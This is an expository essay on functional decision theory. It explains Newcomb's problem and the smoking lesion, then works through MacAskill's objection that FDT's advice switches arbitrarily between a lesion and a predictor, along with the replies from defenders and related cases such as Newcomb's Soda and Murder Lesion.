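# Functional decision theory and the switch in its advice when a predictor replaces a physical cause

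## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and three decision theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent asks which output of her own decision-making would have the best results, and acts on the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two established theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). They argued that agents who follow FDT get more utility, meaning more of whatever they want, across a range of standard puzzles.

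Most of the argument rests on two of those puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already either put a million dollars in a box or left it empty, based on its forecast of a person's choice. In the smoking lesion, a lesion, or bodily defect, has already determined how likely a person is to get cancer. Followers of FDT reason as if the forecast depended on their choice, but not as if the lesion did. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor.

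### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, brought it into print. An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago a predictor forecast which she would do, put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away. The agent knows all of this, and she also knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time. (The 99% comes from later versions, including Yudkowsky and Soares's. Nozick asked his readers only to suppose that the prediction was almost certainly correct.)

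| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each choice has a simple argument in its favor. People who take one box nearly always find a million dollars in it, and people who take both nearly always go home with $1,000. On the other hand, the million dollars is either already there or it isn't, and in each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Philosophers call an option that does better in every column "dominant".

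A predictor can be 99% accurate overall without meeting the conditions for Newcomb's problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) requires, among other things, that the predictor be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 99% of the time but never fills a box, so nobody gets rich by one-boxing. Neal also requires that nothing the agent privately knows about herself should shift her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, whichever choice she makes. And she must have ample time to think after the boxes are closed, since her earlier thoughts could have influenced the forecast in the ordinary causal way.

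### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares take their other case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Smokers get the disease more often only because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent must decide whether to smoke, but she can't tell whether she has the lesion and can't do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

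Most people who think about it say yes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the case as what statisticians call confounding, in which a common cause of the habit and the disease produces an association between them even if neither affects the other. He uses it as his teaching example because he finds it relatively uncontroversial, and he calls Newcomb's problem far more controversial.

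But in both problems, something the agent can no longer change has settled her chances of getting the million, and she can take a sure thousand. Taking the thousand is evidence that she won't get the million. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded in 1978 that a rational agent has to treat the problems alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and abstaining. CDT leads to the first pair of choices and EDT to the second. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory on which she takes one box and smokes, because that combination does best on average.

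### Three probabilities

EDT, CDT and FDT share most of their machinery. Each ranks options by expected value: take every possible state of the world, multiply the value of the outcome by the probability of that state, and add up the results. In symbols,

value of *a* = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

where *a* is an act, *s* runs over the states of the world, and *u* is the value of doing *a* in state *s*. The probability has to take account of the act. Otherwise a student could reason, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she had better not study. Her mistake is to forget that studying makes passing more likely. The three theories disagree about how to fill in the word "supposing".

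EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability P(*s* | *a*), which is the probability an agent would give to *s* on learning that she had done *a*. This probability reflects every correlation between the act and the world, whatever its source.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent would be 99% confident that the box was full if she learned that she had one-boxed, and 1% confident if she learned that she had two-boxed. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT favours one-boxing.

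Conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Causal decision theorists want a probability that ignores such connections. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability that *s* would come about if the agent were to do *a*, and Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in print.

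This is now often written P(*s* | do(*a*)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, she sets the act directly, recalculates the probabilities of its effects, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

The choice has no causal effect on the contents of the opaque box. If *p* is the agent's probability that the box is full, CDT therefore values one-boxing at *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more. At even odds, for example, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. But an agent who knows that she follows CDT, and knows how good the predictor is, will expect the box to be empty. If *p* is 1%, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes.

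FDT applies CDT's method to the agent's decision function instead of her physical act. Her *decision function*, *f*, is the mapping from situations to choices that her deliberation carries out. FDT uses P(*s* | do(*f* = *a*)), the probability of *s* on the supposition that *f* outputs *a* in this situation. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain that an agent following FDT asks which output of her decision function would have the best outcome, while a causal decision theorist asks which physical act would.

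In everyday choices the three probabilities are equal, because only the act's effects vary with the act. They differ when someone has predicted the act. In the diagram that a follower of FDT uses for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from *f* to her choice and another from *f* to the prediction. The box is 99% likely to be full if *f* is set to one-boxing and 1% likely if *f* is set to two-boxing. The expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box.

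By the time an agent like this has finished reasoning, she is nearly sure that she will take one box, and so about 99% sure that the million is there. An obvious objection is that she should then take the other thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this involves imagining her hand moving while her decision function stays the same. To imagine herself two-boxing, she has to imagine that this same reasoning had led her to take both boxes, and then the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty.

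### Two calculators

That answer assumes that a forecast made last week can depend on a decision made today. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and it doesn't require a signal to travel backwards in time. Something depends on a decision in this sense if it would have been different had the decision function's output been different.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Neither calculator affects the other, and their designs may be entirely different, but they agree because they compute the same function. A cosmic ray could corrupt one of the displays, so the inference isn't certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that such errors only weaken the connection.

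They give two examples to show what subjunctive dependence includes and excludes. In the first, a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. Her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. On this account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second, the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours are only statistically correlated, and an agent who follows FDT ignores such correlations.

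Newcomb's predictor, they say, is like the second calculator. To forecast the agent's choice well, the predictor needs some representation of how she decides, whether a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. Her decision function is therefore both in her own head and in the predictor's model of her. The lesion contains no such model, and whether it gives her cancer doesn't depend on a prediction of whether she will smoke. So when she imagines her deliberation ending differently, she also imagines a different forecast, but the same chance of cancer.

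This also gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reply to the argument from dominance. That argument compares the two rows of the table within a single column, which means changing the agent's choice while holding the forecast fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for the sum above, 6288 + 1048, while the correct answer is still 7336. A causal decision theorist is unlikely to be persuaded, because she thinks a sound comparison holds the past fixed.

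Another of their arguments doesn't presuppose FDT. An agent who follows CDT would accept a binding promise to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made the forecast, because the promise would cause a forecast of one-boxing. Before the cancer has spread, she would turn down a binding promise not to smoke, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking and her health would be no better. So CDT itself implies that the predictor and the lesion differ in some way that matters to planning. The two sides dispute whether the difference still matters once the forecast has been made, and the argument can't settle that.

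### A lesion that fills the box

Associations with smoking and cancer make it hard to see how much of one's verdict comes from the physical mechanism, so it helps to compare the lesion and the predictor using the same two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Gibbard and Harper, show that the problems are already close. Relabelling "predisposed to two-box" as "has the lesion", "forecast of two-boxing" as "cancer", and "empty box" as "dead" turns the probabilities for Newcomb's problem into probabilities for the smoking lesion. The reverse relabelling turns the smoking lesion into a problem about boxes.

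Suppose that half of all people have a physical condition, S. Among those who have it, 99% take one box. Among those who lack it, 1% do. No one forecasts anything. A blind physical process puts $1,000,000 in a person's opaque box exactly when that person has S. (MacAskill describes a condition of this kind without figures; these figures make it match the 99% predictor.) Among 10,000 people the results look like this:

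| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has S, so the box is full | 4,950 people get $1,000,000 | 50 people get $1,001,000 |
| Lacks S, so the box is empty | 50 people get $0 | 4,950 people get $1,000 |

Of the 5,000 people who take one box, 4,950 (99%) find it full. Of the 5,000 who take both, 50 (1%) find that box full. If "has S" is replaced with "forecast to one-box" and "lacks S" with "forecast to two-box", the table describes Newcomb's problem in a population where half the people one-box. Someone who saw only the choices and the winnings could not tell which of the two processes had filled the boxes.

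An agent who follows EDT uses only those statistics, so her calculations are the same in both cases and she takes one box each time. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes each time because her act influences neither the forecast nor S. An agent who follows FDT has to consider how the money got there. In the lesion version, whether she has S does not depend on the output of her decision function. The probability that she has S therefore stays at one half whichever output she supposes, and her calculation matches the CDT agent's.

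| Theory | Predictor: one box against two | Lesion version: one box against two |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 against $11,000: take one | $990,000 against $11,000: take one |
| CDT, at even odds | $500,000 against $501,000: take both | $500,000 against $501,000: take both |
| FDT | $990,000 against $11,000: take one | $500,000 against $501,000: take both |

In the lesion version, as in the smoking lesion, it is unclear how S can influence the choice of somebody who decides by computing a fixed function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the general point that a fixed function with fixed inputs has a fixed output, which no lesion can change. S must therefore act somewhere else. It may change the function's inputs, such as the agent's tastes, or it may bypass the function and produce the act directly.

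Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion in the smoking lesion problem affects the agent's tastes. She likes smoking if she has the lesion and slightly dislikes it if she doesn't, but she can't know which is true of her. They find this so contrived that they call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. They also object that it is unfair to EDT, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, so the correlation that deters them from smoking would vanish.

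Newcomb's problem is open to the same objection. If everyone followed EDT, everyone would take one box, and the figures of 99% and 1% could not arise. The figures require a population whose members decide in different ways, and an agent who has no reason to think she is an exception.

With that granted, the case can be made coherent. Levinstein and Soares handle a related puzzle by letting a lesion override the decision function some of the time, and the same device works here. Suppose that for 98 people in 100, whether they have S determines their choice, so those with S take one box and those without it take both. The other two choose by deliberation, and half of those who deliberate take one box. Then 99% of people with S take one box, and 1% of people without it do, as required. Suppose also that nobody can tell by introspection whether deliberation or S determined their choice.

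An agent who follows FDT now reasons that her output matters only in the 2% of cases where it determines what she does. In those cases, S is as likely as not whatever she outputs, and two-boxing gains her $1,000. The gain averages only $20 over all cases, but two-boxing never loses her money. The table's figures for FDT cover only the 2% of cases where her output determines her act.

### The missing account of counterfactuals

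Everything that separates FDT from CDT depends on supposing that the decision function gives a different output from the one it actually gives. This is stranger than supposing that a hand moves differently, because the function's output is a mathematical fact. If *f* outputs one-boxing in this situation, there is no possible world in which it outputs two-boxing in the same situation, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they have no agreed theory of how to evaluate one.

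Yudkowsky and Soares name this gap as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula avoids it by taking a diagram of the dependencies as given. That is reasonable for causal diagrams, because Pearl has explained how to work them out from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe doing so as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares also ask for an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together, since a real predictor would work with an imperfect copy of the agent.

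Yudkowsky and Soares show that the agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. Using a different function is possible, but the predictor has modelled the one she actually uses. For the forecast to change, she must still imagine that everyone who modelled her actual function got a different result from it, which is impossible.

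They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false may well be supposing something true. An agent who follows FDT is nearly certain that she will take one box, so to consider taking both she has to suppose something she believes to be mathematically false. Their better argument is that she doesn't need a general theory, because she only has to work out how a particular forecast would change, and people answer questions like that fairly well in ordinary life.

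MacAskill is much less forgiving. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he gets a world with different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, which doesn't help someone choose between boxes. He also cites an argument that the probability FDT needs cannot exist, because a probability function must assign probability 1 to every logical truth. Without an account of these counterfactuals, he writes, FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory.

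For now, anyone applying FDT has to use judgement to draw the arrows. This is easy enough when a predictor faithfully simulates the agent or when a lesion does not depend on her reasoning, but much harder when a forecaster only partly understands her.

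## MacAskill's objection: no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor

MacAskill's objection concerns cases between a lesion and a faithful simulation, such as a forecaster who only partly understands a person. In a few paragraphs of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that FDT treats statistical regularities very differently from predictions although no sharp line separates the two, so its advice must change suddenly at a point where nothing important changes. He wrote the essay as an informal note and apologised for its sloppiness, so readers must fill in some of the steps.

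MacAskill makes two arguments, one in which the physical condition S stays the same but another agent starts reading it, and one in which S itself turns into a predictor.

### An intermediary who reads S

MacAskill starts with the lesion version of Newcomb's problem, in which S makes people take one box and a blind process puts the million in the boxes of those who have S. An agent who follows FDT takes both boxes. MacAskill then replaces the blind process with another agent, who examines each person and puts the million in that person's box if she sees that S will make them a one-boxer.

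Nobody's choice or winnings need change. But MacAskill writes that, because an agent is now making predictions, a follower of FDT will "presumably" want to take one box. If so, she goes from valuing two-boxing $1,000 more than one-boxing to valuing one-boxing $979,000 more than two-boxing ($990,000 less $11,000). He asks why it should matter so much that S influences the box through another agent.

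MacAskill then considers intermediate cases, in which the agent who reads S might have no grasp of what her actions imply, or only a partial one. One can picture a line of clerks. The first follows a written instruction to put a packet in the box whenever a lamp turns green. A later one knows that the lamp detects S and that the packet contains money. Clerks further along know more and more about how S affects people's thinking, and the last can work out in detail what each person will choose. On MacAskill's reading of FDT, the advice switches at some point along the line, where a clerk stops being "a conduit for a causal process" and starts running the right sort of algorithm.

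The argument has four steps:

1. A follower of FDT takes both boxes when S fills the box blindly, and one box when a fully informed intermediary reads S and fills it.
2. A series of cases connects the two, and each intermediary in it understands only slightly more than the one before.
3. So somewhere in the series, a slight gain in an intermediary's understanding changes FDT's advice.
4. No such gain could change what a person ought to do, so FDT's advice is wrong somewhere in the series.

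Because there are only two options, step 3 follows from the first two steps if FDT gives definite advice in every case. It may not, because there is still no account of how its counterfactuals work. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also criticises this gap in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Elsewhere in the essay, MacAskill uses the example of a calculator from a foreign land to argue that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. If he is right, FDT may give no answer over a stretch of the series, rather than switching its advice at a particular clerk.

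That would also be a failing, but a different one, and fixing it brings back the original objection. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to a more recent critic, concedes that FDT may be under-defined and proposes building well-defined variants that do the same job. But a variant that gave an answer for every clerk, and different answers for the first and last, would have to switch somewhere between them.

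The word "presumably" suggests that step 1 needs more support. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend one-boxing because the predictor has some representation of how the agent decides. The clerk with the lamp has no such representation. The best-informed clerk knows how the person will think, but only because she has read S, and a follower of FDT might well say that this knowledge doesn't make her relevantly different from the lamp.

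### S turns into a predictor

MacAskill's other argument needs no intermediary. He imagines a sequence of Newcomb problems in which S gradually becomes more complicated and "agent-y", until it closely resembles a predictor making predictions. In steps:

1. A follower of FDT takes both boxes when S is a simple lesion, and one box when S has become a full predictor.
2. A series of tiny physical changes turns the lesion into the predictor.
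3. So some tiny physical change in S alters FDT's advice.
4. No tiny physical change in S could alter what a person ought to do, so FDT's advice is wrong somewhere in the series.

This argument is stronger because its first step doesn't depend on a guess about what followers of FDT would want to say. If the last case in the series involves a predictor that models how the agent decides, it is the ordinary Newcomb's problem. One-boxing there is FDT's best-known result, so a defender of the theory can't give it up.

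The intermediate stages are harder to picture than the clerks, though, and MacAskill doesn't describe any. A lesion causes a tendency to one-box, whereas a predictor models the person who will make the choice and doesn't cause it. To get from one to the other, the series must not only add complexity but also weaken the effect of S on the choice and make S more sensitive to how the person reasons.

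Suppose S is a lump of tissue. At each stage, one more of its cells stops pushing the agent towards a choice and joins a network that reproduces a small part of her deliberation. By the last stage, the tissue has no effect on her and has run through her reasoning in advance. Such a series seems possible in principle, and each stage could be arranged so that 99% of boxes still match the choices. But each step slightly changes how far the contents of the box depend on the decision. FDT relies on that dependence, so even a tiny change in it isn't obviously irrelevant.

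### Abrupt or arbitrary?

MacAskill objects that FDT's advice makes a "sharp jump" and that the distinction behind it seems "arbitrary". A rule can have either fault without the other. If a surgeon operates on tumours of 2 centimetres but never on tumours of 1.9, the rule is abrupt, though tumour size does matter. A rule that made the surgeon gradually more willing to operate the longer the patient's surname was would be arbitrary but not abrupt.

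FDT could likewise have either fault without the other. If its valuation changed gradually from one end of the series to the other, MacAskill could no longer object to a sharp jump, but he could still ask why the mechanism should matter at all when everyone's winnings are the same. The line of clerks mainly supports this second objection. The transformation of S mainly supports the objection to abruptness, since even a critic might think that some differences between a lesion and a full predictor matter.

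"Sharp jump" could mean two things. One is a *change of choice*, a switch in which option the theory recommends. This can happen when the values hardly change, as when two-boxing is worth $1 more than one-boxing in one case and $1 less in the next. The other is a *jump in value*, a sudden large change in the difference between the options' expected values. For example, an agent might think two-boxing $1,000 better with one clerk and $979,000 worse with the next, who knows one more fact about S.

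MacAskill's premises prove only that FDT's recommended choice changes. To show that value also jumps, he has to assume that dependence on a decision is all or nothing, so that each clerk either runs the right algorithm or doesn't. He seems to read FDT this way when he writes of a point of sophistication at which the advice suddenly changes. But Yudkowsky and Soares remark that errors only weaken the connection between two calculators, which suggests that dependence can come in degrees.

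### The nationality predictor

Earlier in the essay, MacAskill argues that most predictors would not simulate the people they predict. If he is right, a defender of FDT can't dismiss the in-between cases as curiosities. A predictor might know only where a person comes from, and rely on Scots tending to one-box and the English tending to two-box. It might instead have records of her past behaviour, or have painted the transparent box in her favourite colour, knowing that she'll struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors runs anything like her algorithm. MacAskill concludes that FDT would class their success as mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems.

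At the usual stakes, EDT favours one-boxing if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Suppose that 60% of Scots and 40% of the English take one box, and that the predictor fills the box for every Scot and nobody else. With equal numbers of each, the predictions are right 60% of the time. One-boxers receive $600,000 on average and two-boxers $401,000. An FDT agent still takes both boxes, because she reasons that no output of her decision function could change where she was born.

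Neal supports MacAskill's claim about how predictors are likely to work. He argues that a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns in facts such as age, course grades and place of birth, and that this could make it accurate enough for EDT and CDT to give different advice. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may remain so. If so, FDT's distinctive advice about human choosers applies mostly to predictors that nobody can build.

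The nationality example, as MacAskill states it, is flawed because people generally know where they come from. An Englishwoman who knows how this predictor works can be certain her opaque box is empty, so even EDT tells her to take the thousand. The case also breaks Neal's rule about private knowledge. The flaw is easy to fix by having the predictor use a fact she doesn't know about herself, such as an undetected gene, but this makes the example look even more like a lesion.

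Defenders of FDT mostly accept the verdict and deny that it's a problem. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) holds that two-boxing is correct whenever the decision procedure has no influence on the prediction, whatever originally motivated the theory. Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested recommending one-boxing only in Newcomb problems that involve the agent's decision function, and not in those that are merely evidential. MacAskill replies that this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

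MacAskill has a point about the simplest argument for one-boxing, which is that one-boxers end up rich. One-boxers also end up richer on average in the nationality example, but there FDT tells the agent to ignore that fact. Defenders of FDT can answer that the average is misleading, because two-boxers do $1,000 better than one-boxers among Scots and also among the English. This is a good answer, but causal decision theorists use the same dominance argument in Newcomb's problem itself. To accept the argument in the nationality example and reject it in Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT has to rely on subjunctive dependence, for which she has no worked-out account.

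The nationality example also raises a problem for MacAskill's argument about the intermediary. A predictor who looks up a birthplace and fills the box accordingly is doing much the same thing as a clerk who reads S, yet MacAskill expects a follower of FDT to two-box with the predictor and "presumably" to one-box with the clerk. His argument would be stronger as a dilemma. If reading S counts as the right sort of prediction, FDT's advice switches somewhere in the series of clerks. If it doesn't, FDT recommends two-boxing against most of the predictors anyone is likely to meet.

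### Two predictors that always agree

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection without a series of cases in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), which describes a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. The second box holds $1,000 as usual. One predictor checks for the gene and puts $3,000 in the first box if the person lacks it. Another runs a 99.9% accurate simulation of the person and puts in $3,000 if the simulation takes one box. The simulation is wrong about exactly the people whose choice doesn't match their gene, so the two predictors always make the same prediction.

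Assuming the 99.9% accuracy holds equally for people who take one box and people who take two, a follower of FDT values one-boxing at $2,997 and two-boxing at $1,003 when the predictor uses the simulation. When the predictor uses the gene, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that she has it, she values them at $1,500 and $2,500. She therefore takes one box in the first case and both in the second, although the two methods would have put the same money in her box.

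Bentham's Bulldog thinks this violates the obvious principle ("Equivalent predictions") that if two methods always give the same forecasts, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used. Suppose both predictors send a signal, and the first to arrive determines how much money goes in the box. A follower of FDT should apparently care which signal arrives first, though surely nobody should. On the figures above, she would take one box only if she thought the simulation's signal had more than about a one-in-three chance of arriving first.

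Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks whether a person has a lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The example doesn't rely on a series of small steps, so it isolates the charge of arbitrariness. It also rules out an easy way of drawing the line, which is to count only correlations between the agent's algorithm and other algorithms. An agent who applied that rule would refuse to smoke, as EDT recommends, merely because an algorithm now links the lesion to the illness.

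Two readers on the forum LessWrong replied that FDT recommends two-boxing against both predictors. One explained that if the simulation errs exactly when a person's choice differs from the one her gene suggests, the simulated choice always follows the gene, so her decision function has no control over it. For example, if she has the gene and takes one box, the simulation by stipulation gets her wrong and takes two, as the gene would suggest. On this reply, what Bentham's Bulldog calls a simulation is an indirect genetic test.

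Whether that reply works depends on why the two predictors agree. If something guarantees that the simulation follows the gene, the reply is right and the example fails. But if the simulation reproduces the agent's reasoning, and its rare mistakes happen to fall on the same people, a follower of FDT does treat the predictors differently. Her reason is that if her decision function's output had been different, the simulation would probably have changed with it and the gene would not. The forecasts would then have differed, even though they agree in every actual case. A critic will answer that only the actual forecasts determined what went in the box, which returns the two sides to their disagreement about whether subjunctive dependence matters.

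### Which premise each reply denies

The most direct reply is that FDT treats the first and last clerks the same. On this view, S stays upstream of the decision no matter who reads it, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes in every case. This would defeat the argument about the intermediary, but not the one in which S becomes a predictor, because the two ends clearly differ there.

Some defenders accept that FDT's advice switches, but reply that a tiny change can sometimes alter what someone ought to do. They point out that any theory that compares expected values must switch somewhere. This answers the complaint about a change of choice, but to answer the complaint about a jump in value, a defender must also deny that dependence is all or nothing.

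None of this answers the charge of arbitrariness. To answer it, a defender has to reject the principle behind the two signals and explain why a predictor's method can matter even when another method would have produced the same forecast.

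## Reply: what matters is dependence on the decision, not the presence of an agent

MacAskill expected a follower of FDT to start one-boxing once an agent reads S and fills the box, but defenders of the theory replied that she would not. Under FDT, her choice depends on whether the contents of the box would have been different if her decision function had given a different output, and that need not depend on whether an agent is involved. A computer that simulates the chooser's reasoning counts as a predictor even if it understands nothing, while a psychology professor who fills boxes by looking at birth certificates does not.

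### The graph with and without the intermediary

One of the first commenters on MacAskill's essay in 2019 made this reply by asking what graph he had in mind. In the lesion version of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from S to both the person's choice and the box, and from her decision function to her choice. The choice and the box determine her winnings. To evaluate an output, a follower of FDT sets the decision function to that output and traces the arrows forward. The arrows lead to the choice and the winnings, but not to the box.

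Adding the intermediary replaces the arrow from S to the box with two arrows, one from S to what she sees and one from what she sees to the box. Neither arrow starts at the decision function, so its output still doesn't change the probability that the box is full. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing with or without the intermediary. The commenter thought MacAskill's conclusion would follow only if S depended on the decision, whereas in the simplest graph S affects the decision.

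The population of 10,000 people from the lesion version makes this concrete. S determined the choices of all but 200 of them, who chose by deliberating, and 100 of those 200 had S. Suppose that all 200 use the same decision function. Their average winnings depend on its output as follows:

| How the money gets into the box | All 200 take one box | All 200 take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A blind process responds to S | $500,000 | $501,000 |
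| An intermediary checks for S | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| An intermediary works out, without error, where each person's reasoning will end | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An intermediary who only checks for S fills the same 100 boxes whatever the function outputs. The advice changes in the bottom row, but the row above it already includes an agent, so an agent's presence can't be the reason for the change.

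### The exchange between Heighn and omnizoid

Heighn, who writes about FDT on LessWrong, gave the same reply in a 2023 debate with omnizoid, Bentham's Bulldog's name on that forum. Heighn first claimed that MacAskill had picked out the wrong factor, because subjunctive dependence is what matters in FDT and there is none between S and the person choosing. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid answered that there is such dependence, since the intermediary's report depends on whether the person will one-box because of the lesion.

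In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn replied that this is only a correlation. MacAskill stipulates that S produces a mere statistical regularity and is not a predictor. Heighn argued that if S doesn't depend on the person's decision, neither does the report of someone who looks at S. The case is then the same as the smoking lesion, where FDT says to smoke.

The qualification "on account of the lesion" actually helps Heighn. In the lesion version, 50 people in 10,000 lack S and take one box anyway. The intermediary leaves their boxes empty because she looked only at S, not at how they would choose. If another person without S reasoned her way to one-boxing, her box would be empty too.

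The last reply in the debate, omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, described the intermediary differently. She looks at the person's brain and acts only if it is likely to output one-boxing. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. It seemed "flatly irrelevant" to omnizoid whether she runs the person's algorithm or relies on something that predicts its result, since the payouts are the same.

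A reader objected in the comments that this was a new problem. MacAskill's intermediary looks only at S, which influences how the person reasons but doesn't depend on it. The reader added that if S did depend on her decision procedure, FDT would recommend one-boxing with or without an agent between S and the box. So whether or not S depends on her decision procedure, adding an agent doesn't change what FDT recommends.

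This is a good answer to the argument as MacAskill wrote it. But omnizoid's conclusion also follows from omnizoid's description, at least if the intermediary works out what the brain will do. The two sides drew different graphs because MacAskill says only that the intermediary "sees that S will cause" the person to one-box, without saying what S is or how she sees this.

### Newcomb's Soda

Two older cases fill in some of those details. The first comes from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which sets out a forerunner of FDT. He wanted to answer a question Nozick had put to one-boxers. When a gene causes both a disease and a harmless habit, most people indulge the habit, because doing so is better whether or not they have the gene. Nozick asked what is different about Newcomb's problem that makes it right to ignore the same argument there.

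Yudkowsky's main genetic example is a gene called CGTA, which causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people more likely to chew gum. Of those who chew gum, 90% die of an abscess before they are 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Under timeless decision theory, the right choice is to chew gum.

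In Newcomb's Soda, a drink takes the place of the gene. Volunteers in a trial drink one of two randomly assigned sodas. One gives them an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and the other a craving for vanilla. They then choose an ice cream. The researchers pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the chocolate soda, and $1,000 to everyone who eats vanilla. Most people who choose chocolate had the chocolate soda, so choosing vanilla is evidence of not getting the million. But the random assignment has already settled who gets it, and eating vanilla adds $1,000 either way.

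This case already contains MacAskill's intermediary, because researchers check who drank which soda and pay out the million accordingly. They may know which ice cream each soda makes people choose, and could forecast most of the choices from their list. Vanilla is still the better choice on Yudkowsky's approach, because no output of the volunteer's reasoning could have changed which soda she got. He published the case nine years before MacAskill's essay, so defenders didn't invent the reply to escape the objection.

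### Murder Lesion

Newcomb's Soda leaves it unclear how a craving affects someone who chooses by computing a fixed function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* addresses this problem with Murder Lesion, a case from the philosopher James Joyce. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot and must decide whether to fire. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that calms the nerves but makes the hands shake. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit. Killing the despot is worth 10, not shooting is worth 0, and missing is worth −30 because he takes revenge on the country.

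Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so under EDT the expected value of shooting is about −17. If her chance of having the lesion stays at 20% whatever she does, the expected value is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she should shoot.

A lesion can't change the output of a fixed function, so in the 2017 workshop version of the paper, the lesion influences which of two algorithms a person is born with. One makes the person shoot automatically in a proportion *y* of cases, and the other makes the person abstain automatically in the same proportion. In the remaining cases, both follow FDT's recommendation. Shooting then adds 2 − 2*y* on average, which is positive as long as *y* is less than 1. The paper concludes that she should shoot, because the correlation between shooting and the lesion arises only in the cases she doesn't control.

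This model can't quite reproduce Joyce's figures if everyone who deliberates shoots, but a small change fixes that. Suppose 10% of people deliberate, whether or not they have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, another 70% shoot automatically and 20% abstain automatically. The other 90% of people without it abstain automatically. Then 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot, as Joyce specified, and the people who deliberate are right to shoot.

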